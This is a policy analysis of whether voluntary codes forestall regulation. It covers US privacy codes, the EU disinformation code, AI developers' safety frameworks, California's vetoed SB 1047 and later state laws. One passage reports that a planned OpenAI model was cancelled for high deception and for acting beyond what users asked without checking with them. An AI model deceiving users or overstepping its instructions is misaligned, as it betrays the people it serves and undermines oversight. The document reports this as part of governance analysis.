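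By late 2026 the United States still had no general federal privacy law, although 22 states had their own. The main proposal in Congress, the SECURE Data Act, had a subcommittee hearing in June. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that it would let people opt out of targeted advertising and would override state laws on the subjects it covers. Democrats object to overriding state laws. ITIF, a think tank that supports the bill, says in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) that any federal privacy bill faces "an uphill battle".

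The bill relies heavily on notice and opting out, much as the NAI's principles did 26 years earlier. This is weak evidence that the bill took its content from the code, because both draw on principles that American officials set out in 1973. The code was in one way stricter about sensitive data, since it ruled out some uses that the bill would allow with a person's consent.

### Europe's disinformation code

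In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed on a Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. The European Commission had warned that it might propose regulation if the results were poor.

In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission found that platforms applied the code unevenly across companies and countries, that signatories lacked common definitions, and that there were no proper indicators for judging progress. Researchers also had too little access to the platforms' data. The Commission attributed some of these problems to self-regulation itself, which provided no way to compel companies to join or penalise those that fell short.

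The European Commission issued detailed guidance in May 2021, and 34 signatories presented a stronger disinformation code in June 2022. The new code had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and it provided for regular public reports and a task force chaired by the Commission. Each signatory could still choose which commitments to accept, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

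Meanwhile, the EU was passing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act regulates how platforms manage these risks rather than banning disinformation, much of which is legal. This lets a legislature act without deciding which statements people may publish. The code describes what managing those risks might involve.

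The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation took effect as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. Full adherence may count as a suitable way for a large platform to reduce risk, and the act's annual independent audit covers the platform's commitments under the code (European Commission, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). This is close to co-regulation, but platforms can still meet their duty to reduce risk in other ways. The EU has since used a code in a similar way for general-purpose AI models.

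Some platforms reduced their commitments before this happened. Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, a few months before the act began to bind the largest platforms. It was the only major platform missing when the Commission announced the integration, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. Google stayed but told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the conversion. Giving a code legal weight can therefore narrow it, because auditors will check promises that were once easy to make.

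X remained subject to the law after leaving the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the act, partly for an inadequate advertising library and for obstructing researchers' access to data, both subjects the code covers.

Other organisations still join. The French group QuotaClimat signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). But a campaign group's signature requires nothing of the platforms, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much the platforms are doing.

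The code's failings probably strengthened the case for a binding duty on disinformation, but they were not the only reason for the act. The Commission proposed the act in December 2020, only three months after assessing the code, and the act also covers illegal content and online marketplaces. The EU would almost certainly have passed a similar law without the code. The code mainly contributed a list of measures that the platforms had already discussed and in many cases tried.

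### Threat, monitoring and sanctions

| | Film and game ratings | American privacy codes | EU disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background threat | Local age limits in 1968, a Senate bill in 1994, state laws in the 2000s | Strong in 2000, weak from late 2001, stronger again around 2008 | A warning in 2018, then a binding act |
| Monitoring | Undercover buyers from the FTC and the ESRB | FTC surveys up to 2000; weak private checks afterwards | Platforms' own reports, plus a yearly independent audit since 2025 |
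| Sanction | Unrated products lose access to major sellers | FTC action over broken promises, but members could leave freely | Fines under the act if a platform fails to reduce risks |
| Result | No lasting law, and good compliance for games | No general federal law, and most programmes gone by 2007 | A legal benchmark, with some commitments dropped |

Courts kept striking down state laws on video games, so the threat of legislation was often weak, yet the industry's compliance improved. It probably helped that compliance was easy to check. Any teenager can test whether a shop obeys a rating, and the FTC published the results for each chain. By contrast, hardly anyone could see what an advertising network did with their data, so the networks could neglect their code with little embarrassment.

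The games industry also had less to lose by keeping its promise. A shop that refuses to sell a game to a 15-year-old loses one sale, and a parent may buy the game anyway. An advertising network that made opting out easy and reliable would have given up some of the data its business depended on.

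## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

Outsiders can check whether a shop follows age ratings far more easily than they can check a company's testing of an AI model, because most of that testing happens before the public sees the model. Developers' promises since 2023 vary in how much they require and in whether outsiders would notice a breach.

### From the White House to Seoul

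In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

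Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. By their own terms, the commitments were therefore a stopgap and not a substitute for law. But nobody set up a way to monitor them. Outsiders would soon notice if a company published nothing about a new model, but they might not find out that it had guarded its weights badly, even after a theft.

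In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, but each member writes its own framework.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, which suggests that at least four of the original signatories still had none. Outsiders can easily spot a missing framework,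 but they have much more trouble judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer sets the threshold and runs most of the tests.

### One rule from threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks contain if-then rules, which require the developer to add certain protections if a model can do something dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage.

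It has been difficult to test whether AI models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a novice could actually make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

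Anthropic added the safeguards anyway in May 2025, as a precaution. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these blocks, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model's weights more tightly.

The same month, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the model, and that the main danger was large numbers of people tricking it into helping them. This may have been a sensible correction, but a company that writes its own rule can also weaken it just before having to meet it.

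OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards people who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

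The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports average 17%.) They did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, although half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

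These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual abuse of children.

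Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Members of Responsible Care, by contrast, polluted more than other chemical companies. But the Forum's members are among the largest developers, with the most to report and the most staff to report it, so their higher average does not show that membership improved their behaviour.

The study also cannot show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what the model can do. Similarly, the German cement makers' climate promise mostly continued an existing trend.

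### Are the frameworks demanding?

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, which shows that much better frameworks were possible even by the industry's own standards.

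All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on the role of internal auditors.

Standards from aviation and nuclear power are harsh for such a young industry, and choosing the criteria involves judgement. The research team works for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped develop the benchmark. The grades also don't measure whether a company follows its framework, and some companies may do more than they promise in writing.

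This vagueness makes compliance hard to judge. A company that promises to "consider" a pause can keep that promise by discussing one, even if it never pauses. Full compliance with a vague framework is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than following a precise one with a few small breaches.

### How the promises changed

Both studies predate the largest revision, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI had loosened parts of its framework in April 2025.

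| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases (2026) | Broader monitoring and stricter isolation of training runs (2026) |
| Loosened | No general promise to pause (2026); main tests every six months instead of every three (2024) | Political persuasion left to the terms of service (2025) |
| Conditional on rivals | Will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead without a strong safety case, or if all close rivals have better safeguards | Would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival already had a similar one |

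Anthropic had promised in its earlier policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It said it changed the policy because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet some of the future requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

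Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the company dropped its promise to pause, but notes that it did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments. The change was therefore within the rules, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome.

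OpenAI's revision drew similar criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. The exception for a rival's release mattered more because it allowed one careless company to lower the standard for another.

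Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In principle, conditional promises could help careful companies coordinate, because each would know that its restraint might lead others to hold back too. But Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards before going ahead applies only if it has strong evidence that all those rivals can contain catastrophic risks, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell.

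### When safety held up a model

The clearest case of a threshold affecting a developer's work came in August 2026. OpenAI had early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

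OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used software tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These measures were expensive, but OpenAI might have taken many of them after the incident even without any framework.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. Reaching the threshold led to stronger safeguards rather than a ban on release, which is how the framework is supposed to work.

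Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

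This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at a leading developer. It is weaker evidence that a published promise stopped this one, as Jain's explanation concerned the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, because few customers want an agent that deceives them. The delay was fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

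The public learned about the cancellation from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI then confirmed. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders would have had to rely on the company or a leak to learn that it had done badly in internal tests.

In November, Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. Under the February rewrite, meeting the threshold did not automatically require the company to stop.

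Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary (Amodei, 2026). They include letting outside evaluators work inside the company, a measure that the White House accord of 2026 also urged on other developers. It is too early to know how much the pause will cost or how long it will last.

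### Missed and kept deadlines

Developers have also missed some of their own requirements. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged the added risk minimal. It then rewrote the policy to allow six months between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself, so a company that publishes no such review may look more reliable without being so.

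Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

Anthropic has done better on some deadlines under its new policy. It published its first risk report in February 2026 and another in August (*Risk Report*, 2026), within the promised six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states that in October the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal itself and also judged the result.

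### Compliance and the case for a law

A compliance record does not show whether a code prevented a law, because legislators can react only to what they know. Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025, eleven months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. If the White House commitments influenced that veto, the promises themselves probably mattered rather than the companies' compliance, which nobody had yet checked systematically.

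Vague promises may help AI developers hold off a law, because a developer that promises "appropriate" measures is unlikely to fail as visibly as the European carmakers did. But legislators who look closely at the wording can cite its vagueness as a reason to pass a law.

Both opponents and supporters of legislation can cite the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Opponents can say that companies already hold back unsafe models. Supporters can answer that a leading developer was within weeks of the planned release of a model that failed its tests, and that another company might have released it.

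Anthropic's weaker promises also give legislators a reason to act, because a company that says it cannot hold back alone is conceding that voluntary restraint has limits. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers, and that national regulation could provide this oversight. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

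Glachant predicts that firms break unenforceable promises when the threat of a law is weak. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite partly fits this prediction, because the company named the political climate among its reasons. But it said the problem was that no law would bind its rivals, not that it had stopped fearing one itself. Its models were also approaching the thresholds at which a promise to pause could become expensive, which might have led to the same decision in any political climate.

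## Did voluntary frameworks help defeat California's SB 1047?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Several opponents had cited the developers' voluntary commitments as a reason to reject the bill, while its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, cited them as a reason to pass it.

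### What the bill required

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, two months after the White House commitments, and introduced it the following February. The early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others that could perform about as well. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer would certify the determination, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in March that nobody can test a model before training it.

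The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and required "reasonable care" instead. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and expensive modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent harms including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

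Much of this overlapped with what companies had promised at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024:

| Duty in the final bill | Existing promise | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol | Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | A legal duty to follow the protocol, which had to be specific enough for outsiders to check |
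| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Internal and external testing | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Withhold a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | A limit set by law |
| Protect models from theft | Protection of model weights | Legal penalties |
| Report safety incidents | A general promise to share information about risks | A report to the attorney general within 72 hours |
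| Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None | The whole duty |
| Hire an independent auditor each year from 2026 | None, though some outsiders tested models | The whole duty |

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also claim damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

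A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared the developer's protocol with those of similar companies. The voluntary frameworks would therefore have helped set the legal standard, much as common industry practice already can in negligence cases.

The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

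### Opponents who cited voluntary efforts

A coalition of business groups led by CalChamber changed how it used the commitments as the bill advanced. In March it complained that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments", federal guidance or foreign law. By 23 August, days before the final votes, it was using the commitments to argue for a no vote. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach and said many of its members had signed the White House commitments for that reason.

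In its 6 September veto request, CalChamber (2024) cited the commitments again and said it would support "something similar in California by way of an Executive Order or bill next year". Of all the letters, this one comes closest to an open attempt to forestall the bill, since CalChamber pointed to existing promises and offered to support a later, presumably milder, measure instead.

OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. But its letter to Wiener also cited the White House commitments, which it said had reinforced its existing practices. At one point the company described them as part of President Biden's executive order, which came three months later. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill, according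 to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had already pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended government licensing of advanced models in 2023, which would have been more intrusive than SB 1047.

Two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, cited a different voluntary arrangement in a joint letter. They wrote that leading developers were already working with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing tests and guidance (SIIA and CTA, 2024). In June, Meta made the related argument that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not exist, because industry and governments were still working out together which tests to use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats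 trying to regulate AI*.

### Opponents who gave other reasons

Many opponents were more worried about innovation. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter saying that its vague wording could "kill California tech", as Local News Matters reports. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) expected the bill to reduce investment and weaken America's lead. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, called the harms theoretical and the costs to California's economy "all too real".

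Others wanted to protect open models, whose published weights anyone can use and modify. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to avoid harming open-source developers. CalChamber said the bill would hold developers liable for what others did with their published weights, which developers can't control. The final text eased this problem by shifting responsibility for a retrained model to anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power on the retraining. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications. Wiener also stressed that developers didn't have to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

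Opposition from Congress may have mattered most to Newsom, because it came from his own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law, that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination, and that companies might leave the state (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". After it was amended, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed some of the changes but said California should defer to Congress on this subject.

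Lofgren did not argue that companies' promises made a law unnecessary. Her point about immature science also weakens the case for those promises, because a commitment to test a model is of little use if the company can't reliably tell whether the model is dangerous.

### Supporters who cited the same promises

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren by citing the companies' own commitments. He argued that a duty to test models and reduce serious risks could hardly be impossible to meet, since developers had promised to do both at the White House and in Seoul. He added that the public should not have to depend on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". When the bill passed, he called it a "commonsense measure" to codify what large companies had already agreed to do, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature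 Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting it, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, also endorsed the bill.

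### How Anthropic changed its position

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. The company described the protocols the bill required as "broadly similar in spirit" to its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Magic. Anthropic had applied its framework to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. This gave legislators evidence from a developer that compliance was feasible.

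But Anthropic used the same experience to argue for a looser law. Applying its framework for the first time had revealed many ambiguities, so it wanted the state to require a protocol without prescribing its contents. The state would punish dishonesty, and a company with a poor protocol would face liability if a catastrophe followed.

Legislators accepted some of these requests:

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
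|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency and created a board |
| Let the state act before any harm only if a protocol was missing or misrepresented, or catastrophe was imminent | Restricted the largest penalties, but let the attorney general seek court orders over any violation |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging reasonable care | Did so |
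| Remove references to perjury and the deletion of models | Removed them |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing | Dropped it |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them in |

In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own version. It now believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. The letter helped the bill's supporters but did not endorse the bill.

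Anthropic also explained that the existing frameworks were not enough because some companies had none, some frameworks were vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. A firm that already bears the cost of a framework has an obvious interest in a law binding competitors that don't, as in the models of Denicolò and Urpelainen. Anthropic's argument is still good, because neither the public nor legislators could check whether companies followed their policies.

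### What Newsom wrote

The bill reached Newsom after passing the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Newsom (2024) did not mention the companies' frameworks, the White House commitments or the Seoul commitments in his veto message. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and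 their capabilities were developing, and he worried about holding back innovation.

The objection about size has some merit. From 2027, the bill let a state agency change the computing power threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum cost could change only with inflation, so the bill could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. Still, this objection probably wasn't decisive, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the computing power used to train them.

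Newsom explicitly rejected two arguments that could have justified relying on voluntary action: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in addressing national security risks. He said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". These statements suggest he did not believe companies' promises were sufficient.

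Newsom came closest to citing a voluntary effort when he mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. Companies did not have to follow that guidance, and SIIA and CTA had recommended the institute's work as an alternative to the bill. But Newsom presented that work as a source of evidence for policymakers, alongside risk analyses by his own agencies. He promised to work with the legislature on a better approach and convened a group of experts to advise on one.

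Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. His description is fair. Covering small models would have meant regulating many more companies, including startups like those whose founders had opposed the bill. These mixed reasons suggest that the message may not fully explain the decision.

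### Did the frameworks influence the veto?

SB 1047 does well on the first question in the checklist for single cases, because it needed only the governor's signature, but badly on the next two. Newsom did not cite the frameworks, and nothing shows that they changed his mind. The White House commitments predated the bill, so there was no earlier period in which he might have supported it without them. He had not promised to sign it, and CalChamber quoted a speech from earlier in 2024 in which he warned against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object".

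But his silence about the frameworks is only weak evidence that they didn't influence him. In the earlier example, governors cited a code in 60% of the vetoes it decided and 40% of the others. With those figures, a veto message that doesn't mention the code would lower the estimated probability that it decided the veto from 30% to about 22%. A governor might also avoid saying that he trusted the companies he had declined to regulate.

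Someone who thinks the frameworks mattered can argue that they worked indirectly, by letting opponents say they supported safety and objected only to this bill. That position was more respectable than opposing all safety rules, and Newsom took much the same one. He agreed that developers needed protocols but was willing to wait for a better law, and waiting would have looked more reckless if the leading developers had published no protocols. The institute whose work he praised also relied on those developers' cooperation. On this account, the commitments made another year without a law seem tolerable, even if Newsom did not consider them a good substitute for one.

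This account is plausible, but it would fit almost any veto of a safety bill after July 2023, and no letter or statement from Newsom supports it directly. His other decisions that month also count against it. Companies had already promised at the White House to label AI-generated audio and images, yet he signed SB 942, which made labelling compulsory for large providers and required them to offer detection tools. The comparison is imperfect because labelling costs much less than the duties in SB 1047 and provoked less opposition.

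The economic explanation has more direct support. Newsom opened his message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he returned to innovation several times. CalChamber had reminded him that the state needed the industry's tax revenue in a difficult budget year. Its coalition had also raised his main objection before he did, that the bill equated size with risk and would miss dangerous models that were cheap to build. He may not have taken the point from the coalition, since other critics could have made it too, but his reasoning was close to the lobbyists' on this issue and not on the commitments.

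Lobbying did not always sway Newsom. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener wrote that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed other AI bills that year. But the coalition against SB 1047 was unusually broad, including large developers, startups, investors and prominent California Democrats. Their opposition and Newsom's worries about the economy would probably have been enough to defeat the bill without any voluntary frameworks.

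The frameworks had a clearer effect on the bill itself. They gave Wiener a model for the bill's central duty and an answer to critics who said companies could not comply. They also gave Anthropic grounds for asking the state to leave the details to developers, which helped make the bill milder before it reached the governor. Without them, Wiener might have written a stricter bill, such as one creating the licensing system Altman had once recommended, or found it much harder to persuade both houses that any bill was workable.

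## Did the companies' frameworks become the content of later state laws?

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The leading developers already had such frameworks, so the law turned part of their existing practice into a legal duty. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### From the veto to SB 53

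After the veto, Newsom commissioned outside experts to write a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025. According to CSIS, it stressed transparency and proposed independent evaluations of models and protection for whistleblowers. The companies were therefore not the only source of ideas for the law that followed.

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety framework requirements in July, after the experts had reported. That month Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law, which would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Of the nine texts CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal had no security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

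The final SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had wanted in 2024. It lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, does not require cloud companies to check their customers, and gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The company endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary agreement would have replaced the state's requirements. SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

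### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall only on those that also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
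- follow that framework, and not mislead the public about whether they do;
- publish a report on each new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

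Developers still decide what their frameworks contain. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a particular test for biological weapons risk before every release. If the company skips the test, the state can seek a penalty. But the company can legally skip the test if it first deletes the promise, then publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

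This is still stronger than the consumer law the FTC enforces, because the state doesn't have to show that a broken promise would have mattered to customers, and it can seek a penalty for a first breach. The law also makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly.

### What the later laws left out

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The laws that passed dropped much of the rest of SB 1047:

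| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
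| Separate duty to withhold a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on cloud companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

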